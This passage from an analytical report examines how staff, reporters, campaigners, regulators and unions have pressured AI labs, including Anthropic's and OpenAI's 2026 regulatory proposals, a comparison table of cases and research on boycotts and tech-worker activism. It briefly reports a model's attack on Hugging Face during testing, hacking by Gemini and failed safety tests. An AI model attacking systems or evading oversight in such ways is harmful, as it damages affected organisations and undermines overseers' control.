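OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining to improve security. Neither company agreed to stop training.

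Anthropic told Axios about the delay before the article came out, so the article cannot have caused the delay. It will probably have more influence on what politicians do next. Representative Greg Casar said the American people deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz said waiting until the next year to act would be indefensible, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. From January, House Democrats could use their new subpoena power to get staff to say on the record what they have so far said only anonymously.

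The article does not show how common these views are. Mills spoke to about two dozen people, some of whom worked elsewhere, while the two companies have thousands of employees. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Nothing in the article suggests that the employees who wanted training stopped had threatened to leave over it.

Anthropic's reply and the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test, both point to the weakness of demands that cover only releases. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports researchers' warning that testing and using models internally also carries risks.

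Keeping models internal would also remove some of the leverage described in earlier sections. Users could not put pressure on a lab by cancelling subscriptions to a model it did not sell. Italy's data protection authority could block ChatGPT only because it was publicly available, and the public report that California requires from developers is due when they release a model. If a lab used its best model only for its own research, the people able to influence it would mainly be its employees, directors, investors and any regulator with power over training.

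### Companies that ask for rules

In most earlier cases, outsiders or staff pressed companies that did not want to change. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of the two leading labs were asking for limits on their own labs.

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so they could check its practices and report incidents. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments because some coordination between competitors may be illegal. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and Altman promised OpenAI would match it. Zvi argues that neither lab has fully kept this promise, because both also want to protect their intellectual property.

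In the essay, Amodei also argued that the pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compared studying those problems in such models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the Future of Life Institute's campaigners asked too early. They might reply that it took three years to make the idea respectable, and that a campaign begun in 2026 would have come too late.

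Donald Trump signed the White House accord on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. OpenAI already had a board committee with power over releases, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators, so they had less to change than companies that had done neither. The accord came after OpenAI's pauses in training and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, so it cannot explain them unless the companies were acting in anticipation of it.

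Amodei's November essay went much further and called for a law with five elements:

- risk assessments whenever a company begins to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when it releases one
- compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed outside bodies, with power for regulators to block training, internal use or release
- embedded evaluators at every frontier company
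- a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help develop its successors, except in safety work
- capability thresholds that a company may not cross without matching improvements in safety

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human involvement. It would give people time to study each new model before it helped make the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the rule for itself. Amodei wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long, which roughly indicates how much further a company may be willing to go if its rivals have to follow.

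Amodei also considered limiting the computing power companies use for AI research. He prefers the thresholds because they reward better safety work, since a company can continue as soon as it has the safeguards. He would have a qualified agency set the levels and suggested the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

OpenAI published its own proposal within hours of Amodei's. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), on 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called on developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the improvements in monitoring they would need before crossing each threshold. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, built on this in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human abilities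 and raising the limits as safeguards improve. They argue that people could lose control of a system too intelligent for them to understand, even if it shares their values.

They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. In symbols, if a model gives the pieces that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

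Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8. Their product is 1/16, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time, so the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers could agree, for example, not to train a model below a certain perplexity until they can show that people can still monitor it.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists several objections to this measure. Pachocki admits that it is hard to compare between labs and misses the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. An agreement without those terms would be no easier to enforce than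 the White House accord.

OpenAI said it wanted common standards because its September pause had hurt its competitive position, and because a lab that slows down alone cannot know whether the others are doing the same. The Future of Life Institute had faced the same problem with its 2023 pause letter.

The companies still do not want what the campaigners want. Neither proposal would stop AI development, and Amodei still calls a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the research group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants AI research and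 development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed, he would have development resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

The disagreement depends largely on how long safety research will take. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, the United States might slow down alone without falling behind, and his law could work. If researchers need ten years, no American law would be enough by itself. Neither side can prove its estimate, but if Amodei is wrong, the mistake would be harder to correct because the more capable models would already exist.

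The federal government, at least under Trump, is now reluctant to regulate AI, while the labs, their staff and many campaigners are all pressing it for rules. They will compete over what the rules contain, and the companies have a large advantage because they can offer a detailed proposal and know better than lawmakers which limits they could easily meet. Their response when Congress considers a bill with fixed thresholds and penalties will be better evidence of their sincerity than their support for the general idea, which commits them to very little.

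### Do such rules protect the largest companies?

In October 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, or shaping the rules for its own benefit. He said the state laws it encouraged were damaging start-ups. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, renewed the objection after the November essay, according to Freedom Bunker. He argued that labs with many lawyers would write the rules and then shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI without addressing how to control the officials who could switch it off.

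Amodei replies that the law should cover only frontier companies, so most start-ups would never have to comply. That answers Sacks's complaint about small firms in general, but not Le Pogam's about those that want to become frontier labs. If the assessments, tests and evaluators cost $100 million a year whatever the size of the company, they would add 0.5% to the spending of a lab that spends $20 billion a year. They would add 10% for a challenger that spends $1 billion, which might be enough to discourage its investors.

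Other parts of the proposal would hurt the leading companies more than newcomers. The 60 to 90 days of waiting would apply mainly to whoever was ahead, because a newcomer still catching up would not have a much more capable model. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm even if they have complied with the federal rules. A company that sought regulation mainly for protection would probably ask instead for one weak federal law and immunity from lawsuits.

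Anthropic could still gain from a law that slowed Google, because it has delayed its next model while Google continues to launch new ones. Lawmakers could answer the objection about newcomers by funding the tests publicly or by charging companies in proportion to their spending. Le Pogam's worry about officials would need a different remedy, such as a right to challenge a blocked release in court. After its experience with the Pentagon in 2026, Anthropic has as much reason as any start-up to want that right.

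## What the cases show when compared

In the table, "nothing" means that the people pressing the company could not withhold labour, business or legal permission from it, though they could still publish or persuade.

| Case | Who pressed (what they could withhold) | What they wanted | What they got | How fast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | Staff (labour) | An end to the contract and to work on weapons | No renewal, and a pledge on weapons | Two months | Google deleted the pledge in 2025 |
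| Pause letter, 2023 | Campaigners (nothing) | Six months without training stronger models | Nothing | – | No lab ever agreed |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data protection authority (market access) | Nine measures on privacy and age | Seven before the service returned | Four weeks | No known reversal |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Staff (labour) | Altman's return and a new board | Both, though one director stayed | Two days | Altman still runs OpenAI |
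| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Reporters and former staff (nothing) | Freedom to criticise the company | Release from the clause | Six days | No known reversal |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–25 | Two attorneys general (a promise not to object) | Nonprofit control and safety powers | Both, but investors' profits lost their cap | Seven months, then six more for the terms | In force by contract |
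| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Reporters, campaigners and parliamentarians (nothing) | A safety report, a timetable and testers' names | The report and the names | Three weeks for the report, five months for the names | California law now requires prompt reports |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | A reporter (nothing) | Answers | Deletion of rules on romance with children | Before publication | No known reversal |
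| ChatGPT's parental controls, 2025 | Bereaved parents (a settlement) | Damages and safeguards | Parental controls | Five weeks | In use, but alerts often failed in tests |
| Character.AI, 2024–25 | Parents (a settlement), regulators and senators | Protection for children | No open-ended chat for under-18s | One year | No known reversal |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Users (subscriptions) | The old model back | Its return for subscribers | One week | OpenAI retired it in February 2026 |
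| Grok's images, 2026 | Several governments (market access) | No sexualised images of real people | A partial block | 12 days | Unreliable when reporters tested it |
| Anthropic's limits, 2026 | The Pentagon (contracts) | Removal of two limits | Nothing | – | Exclusion stands while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |
| OpenAI's Pentagon contract, 2026 | Staff and users (labour, subscriptions) | Tighter limits | New wording on surveillance | Three days | No known change |
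| Google's Pentagon agreement, 2026 | Staff (labour) | No classified work | Nothing | – | Agreement in force, union application pending |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Commerce Department (legal permission) | No access for foreign nationals | Withdrawal of two models | Hours | Fable 5 returned after 18 days with a new filter |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | Staff of several labs (nothing threatened) | A government slowdown of AI | No law, though two labs endorsed the letter | – | Still no law |
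| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's own researchers (nothing threatened) | Attention to failed tests | No October release | Before launch | Unreleased when last reported |

### Cost, speed, permanence and evidence

In 14 of these 18 cases, the company did at least some of what it was pressed to do, but most of the changes required little sacrifice. People who had nothing to withhold from the companies still put issues on the agenda and got companies to delete a rule, end a contract clause and name three testers, but they did not win a pause.

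The major concessions came mainly from bargaining. OpenAI's board gave up its choice of chief executive, OpenAI abandoned its first plan for restructuring, and Anthropic took two models off the market. GPT-6.1 Astra is the main exception, because OpenAI's researchers made no threats. But they had test results that the company had asked them to produce, which few petitioners have.

Companies acted within hours or days when they could comply by editing a document or switching something off. Bargaining took longest over OpenAI's restructuring, where the terms were complicated and the attorneys general were able to wait. Agenda-setting was slowest when companies would have to give up a lot to act on the idea. Three and a half years passed between the pause letter and Dario Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and he gave reasons other than the letter for changing his mind.

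Google's return to military work fits the idea that a company keeps a promise longer when it was persuaded to make it than when it was threatened. Anthropic's leaders believed in their two limits and kept them even when they lost the Pentagon's business as a result. But Anthropic also weakened its promise to pause, which it had made voluntarily. Concessions written into signed agreements and statutes look most likely to last, whatever the executives believed.

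The causal evidence is also strongest for bargaining, because threats can be dated and the company often drops a plan it had published. It is nearly as strong for the press's two quickest successes, Meta's rules and OpenAI's exit agreements. It is weakest for preference-shaping, because outsiders rarely see managers change their minds, so the table probably understates how often this happens.

### How the routes combine

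Staff often know about a problem but cannot force a change. Reporters can publicize it but cannot force anyone to act, and regulators can force a company to act but may not know what to look for. Several of the larger changes needed all three. A reporter obtained Meta's internal rules, and 44 attorneys general then cited them in a warning to the industry. Former OpenAI employees helped explain the company's restructuring to the two officials who could obstruct it.

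An invented example shows how much each step matters. Suppose staff disclose half of all serious problems, reporters cover half of those, and regulators act on one in five of the problems reporters cover. Regulators would then act on 5% of all serious problems. If fear led staff to disclose only one problem in ten, that figure would fall to 1%, even if reporters and regulators behaved as before. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers could therefore matter well beyond their own cases. Disclosure by staff matters less when users can see the fault themselves, as they could with ChatGPT's data leak in 2023 and Grok's pictures.

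### What larger studies find

Brayden King, who studies organisations at Northwestern University, examined boycotts that five national US newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005. He found 133 boycotts of 177 companies, and about 25% won a concession, according to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). That is far below the 14 in 18 in the table, which may be because people tend to write about cases where pressure worked.

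In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), King found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention. The effect was stronger if the company's reputation had recently declined. OpenAI's caution after the attack on Hugging Face fits this finding. Google's behavior fits it less well, because the company kept releasing models after disclosing hacking by Gemini.

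King later separated two kinds of harm in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011). Market disruption makes it harder for a company to raise or use money, and he measured it by the fall in the share price. Mediated disruption damages the company's image through third parties such as newspapers. Public demonstrations and celebrity endorsements brought more coverage but had no direct effect on the share price. Continued coverage lowered the price by an average of 0.7% for each day of national attention.

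Such coverage can't move OpenAI's share price because the company isn't listed, and Anthropic wasn't listed until November 2026. If King's average applied to Anthropic at a value of $1.3 trillion, a day of national coverage would cost its shareholders about $9 billion on paper. The average may not apply to an AI company three decades later, but a listing does give campaigners a new way to hurt a lab.

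A second study, by Mary-Hunter McDonnell, King and Sarah Soule, followed 300 large companies from 1993 to 2009. About 22% of the 210 boycotts ended with the company giving in, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015). The researchers also found slower changes. The share of companies with a social responsibility committee rose from about 13% to 28%, and the share publishing a report on the subject rose from almost zero to 26%. These reforms usually lasted, partly because the people hired to run them argued for the cause from inside the company.

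AI labs' safety teams have been less durable. OpenAI disbanded two in 2024. Unlike a committee that writes an annual report, a safety team competes with product teams for computing power, so the finding may apply better to model cards than to safety research.

King doubts that activists often change what managers think. He believes one of activists' main functions is "just to change what issues people talk about". According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, he has also suggested that companies might now do better to "wait it out", because boycotts have become so common that the public moves on quickly.

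### What tech workers do, and what they think works

Boag and colleagues classified 150 actions by tech workers, drawn from entries tagged "ethics" in an archive of news reports up to 2021. They found 73 letters and petitions, which don't directly cost the employer money, and only 11 protest strikes. They did not calculate success rates for each type, so their count cannot show whether strikes work better than letters and petitions.

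They do offer an explanation, taken from the labour organiser Jane McAlevey: "High concession costs require high power." A vocal minority of cleaners could win cheap improvements, but nurses who want more staff for each patient may have to strike. Project Maven fits this explanation better when the petition is not considered alone, because nine influential Google engineers also refused to build an "air gap", a physical separation between the machines holding government data and all others. Without one, Google would have struggled to compete for secure contracts. In 2026 DeepMind's organisers had discussed stopping work but had not done so.

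Mohamed Abdalla, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, studied a wider range of actions, including leaks, lawsuits and individual resignations. For *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* (2025), he searched US newspapers for actions by workers at Google and Microsoft, and he and a colleague identified 153 actions from 11,859 articles. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22%, and lawsuits 16%. The most common cause was pay, benefits and employment status, at 28%, and military work and the war in Gaza together accounted for 14%.

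The number of reported actions peaked in the late 2010s, but newspapers may have since lost interest in the subject, which would make activism seem to decline even if it had not. Abdalla thinks success has also become rarer, partly because companies retaliate more and write clauses into contracts that bar them from cancelling under pressure from workers. Such a clause raises *C*, the cost of conceding, in the formula *p* × *L* > *C*.

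Abdalla then asked current and recent employees who had taken part in such actions to judge 37 types of action. They saw four at a time and picked the most and least effective. An action's score is the share of its appearances in which people picked it as most effective minus the share in which they picked it as least effective. For example, if an action appeared eight times and people picked it as most effective five times and least effective once, it would score 5/8 − 1/8 = 0.5. The employees judged risk in the same way.

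The participants generally rated actions they thought more effective as riskier too, with a correlation of 0.58 (where 1 is a perfect match). Strikes and other disruptive actions scored highest of the protests on both measures. The participants thought public resignations were much more effective than quiet ones and only slightly riskier. But Abdalla consulted eight people, and only five completed the ratings. The scores reflect the beliefs of a few activists, who may be wrong about what influences executives.

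### From protest to union

A petition that fails may still help staff to organise. In *Unlikely Organizers*, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) found that protest over social issues made activism over pay and conditions more likely at the same technology company six months to a year later. They argue that this happens because professionals who want their work to benefit society protest together, come to trust one another and end up in conflict with management. Harsh management could also cause both kinds of protest, which would make the effect look stronger than it is.

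DeepMind's union drive roughly follows this course, since it grew out of anger about the weapons pledge. But organising does not lead quickly to bargaining, especially in the United States. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 organisers from 28 American workplaces for *The Future of Tech Labor*. They explain that unions usually have to win a majority at one company at a time. A minority union, such as the Alphabet Workers Union at Google, can collect dues but cannot negotiate a contract. Speaking out is also risky for the many tech workers whose visas are tied to their employer.

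### Do radicals help moderates?

Abdalla argues that tech workers' movements need a radical wing, with larger demands and more confrontational methods, because executives might then prefer to deal with the moderates. He cites the view that Martin Luther King gained influence because the US government feared having to face Malcolm X instead. Abdalla does not rule out violence in every circumstance, but he says a radical wing need not be violent.

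The research Abdalla reviews on how radicals affect social movements is mixed. Work by Herbert Haines on the civil rights movement, and a 2022 study by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, found that radicals can increase support for moderates. Haines also warned that radicals can discredit a whole movement. A 2015 study by Tompkins found that violent radical wings brought more repression but did not necessarily prevent progress. Boag and colleagues cite research by Stephan and Chenoweth that found nonviolent campaigns against oppressive governments twice as likely to succeed as violent ones. Abdalla replies that later critics accuse Stephan and Chenoweth of choosing their data selectively. None of these studies concerns a campaign against an AI lab.

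The AI cases give his argument little support. The pause letter may have made audits seem moderate, since Altman told the Senate that he preferred them to a pause, but OpenAI had already written favourably about independent review. The 2025 hunger strikers won nothing from Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and there is no sign that they helped anyone else win concessions. Google dismissed dozens of employees after the 2024 sit-ins, and far fewer signed the 2026 petition than the 2018 one. The drop fits Tompkins's finding about repression, but it had other likely causes.

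### When a rival takes the work

Campaigners can win a concession and still not achieve their aim, because a rival can step in. Palantir took over much of the work on Maven after Google left, and when Anthropic kept its limits, OpenAI signed an agreement within hours. The risk of being replaced is a weaker explanation for why companies refuse to concede, because Google had willing rivals in 2018 and still gave up the contract.

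The possibility that a rival will do what one company refuses to do also matters only for some demands. It matters most for military contracts and pauses in development, where the aim is to stop something from happening anywhere. It did not matter for the contract that bound OpenAI's former employees, because only OpenAI could release them from it. Nor did a rival's behaviour make ChatGPT's parental controls less useful to the families who had them.

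Even then, a rival may be slower or less capable. Suppose a company refuses a contract and its replacement delivers 80% of the same capability a year later. The refusal has caused a year's delay and a permanently weaker system, which may or may not justify what the company loses. The Pentagon needed up to 180 days to remove Claude, and officials were soon asking for Anthropic's next model.

Staff can press the whole industry at once to try to stop one company from taking work that another refuses. Boag and colleagues describe how each company's promise not to build a Muslim registry made the next company's promise easier. Google and OpenAI staff tried something similar over military AI with their 2026 letter, but failed. The registry was only a proposal, whereas the Pentagon was offering contracts and had just punished the company that refused.

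Abdalla suggests that workers should also build competing companies with better standards. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, shows the difficulty with this approach. It gave staff at other companies an employer to move to and an example to cite, but it also became another competitor in the AI race, which many of its own researchers now want to slow.

### When nobody enforces the promise

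A different explanation of failure is that companies withdraw a concession when it becomes expensive and nobody can make them keep it. Google's weapons pledge, Anthropic's promise to pause and OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o all fit. Each company could reverse its decision alone, and did so when competition or legal risk had made the old position less attractive. (OpenAI gave low use as its reason for retiring GPT-4o.)

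Some unenforced concessions have lasted. Amazon's one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition became indefinite in May 2021, although no federal law required it. Boag and colleagues point out that companies could still resume sales if they stopped fearing a backlash. OpenAI's release of its former staff has also lasted, but it places very little burden on the company. Explaining why other concessions did not last therefore requires both the growing burden of keeping them and the lack of anyone to enforce them.

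OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California have an enforcer, but they are only 14 months old, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI has had to give up a valuable release to keep them. That would be the hardest test, and if OpenAI still keeps to the agreements then, the case for enforceable promises will be much stronger.

### What the Hollywood unions won

Informal pressure leaves employees dependent on such promises. The labour-law site OnLabor doubted that informal staff groups could have a lasting influence on products without stronger protection from retaliation. US film and television writers and actors, who have recognised unions, negotiated terms on AI in 2023 that employers cannot remove on their own.

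The Writers Guild of America went on strike on 2 May and reached a tentative agreement on 24 September, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. It had proposed that studios should not use AI to write or rewrite its members' material. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology, according to Vice's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes, Studios Can Use AI*. After nearly five months the guild had won more than meetings but less than a ban. WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence* and WGA's *Know Your Rights* set out the main terms:

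- AI does not count as a writer, so someone who reworks an AI draft receives the pay and credit of a first writer
- a studio may not require a writer to use AI
- a studio must tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material
- studios must meet the guild to discuss how they use AI and plan to use it

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, ratified its own contract that December with 78% approval, according to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*. A studio needs an actor's consent to use a digital replica made during a job, and usually has to pay again (SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024)). But a producer may still refuse to hire an actor who won't agree to a replica, according to SAG-AFTRA's own *A.I. Consent* (2024). A studio that wants to use a wholly artificial performer in a human role must notify the union and bargain in good faith. The union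 cannot veto the decision, according to TheWrap's *What SAG-AFTRA’s Contract Gives — And Doesn’t Give — on AI Protection*.

A contract like this binds the employer for a fixed period. Google could delete its weapons pledge in a day, but a studio that wants to drop the disclosure rule has to negotiate with the guild.

A grievance procedure gives workers somewhere to take a complaint besides the press. Under the actors' contract, disputes over artificial performers go to an arbitrator, but Loeb & Loeb's *Artificial Intelligence Terms of SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract* (2023) notes that the arbitrator can award only money. A similar clause at an AI lab might compensate staff after a launch without delaying it. A union can improve such terms when it renegotiates. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* describes an agreement under which damages can exceed what a human performer would have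 earned.

A lawful strike makes the threat more believable. Members vote first, so each knows how many others are likely to stop work, and the law protects them from dismissal for striking. American employers may still hire permanent replacements in a dispute over pay, so strikers need to be hard to replace. AI researchers with scarce skills are hard to replace, but they have no recognised union to organise the vote.

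None of the Hollywood terms controls when a company releases an AI model. The unions bargained with studios that use AI, and OpenAI was not a party to the contracts. American law also obliges employers to bargain over matters close to the core of employment, which include pay, credits and the use of an actor's face but probably not a product launch. The union members also had a shared interest because AI threatened their work, whereas employees of AI labs often own shares that rise in value when a launch succeeds.

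Unions sometimes bargain for the public as well as their members. Boag and colleagues mention the Los Angeles teachers' strike, whose demands included green space for children and a legal defence fund for immigrant parents. They also describe a 2021 contract at the software company Glitch, the first for software engineers, which set no wage floors and focused on basic rights at work. A union at an AI lab could similarly ask for outside safety tests, if its members were willing to lose pay over them.

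### Missing failures and convenient explanations

Famous cases are a biased sample. Suppose staff organise 100 petitions and 10 succeed. If newspapers report 8 of the successes but only 18 of the 90 failures, readers will see 8 successes in 26 petitions, or 31%, when the true rate is 10%. King's 25% figure has the same weakness, because he counted only boycotts that had reached a national newspaper. Even careful searches miss many actions. Abdalla's collection and the archive that Boag and colleagues used had only about 40% of their actions in common.

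Some successes are hidden too, because when a manager drops a plan for fear of a revolt, there is no petition to count. The true effect of pressure could therefore be larger or smaller than the famous cases suggest, but the success rate of open campaigns is almost certainly lower.

Companies' explanations are unreliable because they can understate or overstate outside influence. Character.AI left out the lawsuits it was still fighting, while OpenAI credited two attorneys general whose agreement it still needed. Campaigners also have reasons to claim victories. A statement is more credible when it embarrasses the person making it, as when Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed its Pentagon deal.

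### By what right do staff decide?

A few thousand well-paid, unelected engineers do not represent the public, and Abdalla notes that American tech workers lean towards the Democratic Party. This objection to their influence is most serious over military work, where an elected government has decided what it wants to buy. OpenAI's staff gave critics another example in 2023, when they overrode a nonprofit board that had a duty to humanity while many of the staff were waiting to sell shares.

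Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, acknowledges that AI researchers and engineers are "a relatively privileged group" but still wants them to act as a check on their employers. Reis argues that governments often have reason to rely on powerful companies instead of restraining them, so regulation alone will not be enough. If employees stay quiet, the decision usually remains with a chief executive, who is also unelected, instead of passing to the public.

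That reply is convincing for some kinds of pressure. An employee who refuses to build a weapon is deciding only about her own work, and the government can look for another supplier. An employee who reveals a failed safety test gives voters and legislators information they need. The staff letter of July 2026 went further by asking the government to decide.

The reply is much weaker if a small group is so hard to replace that it can dictate a release or a defence policy. Such a group could also force a dangerous launch, for example because a share sale depended on the launch. People who want staff to have more influence over safety therefore have good reason to prefer rights to disclose and to refuse, with the final decision made by an accountable public authority.
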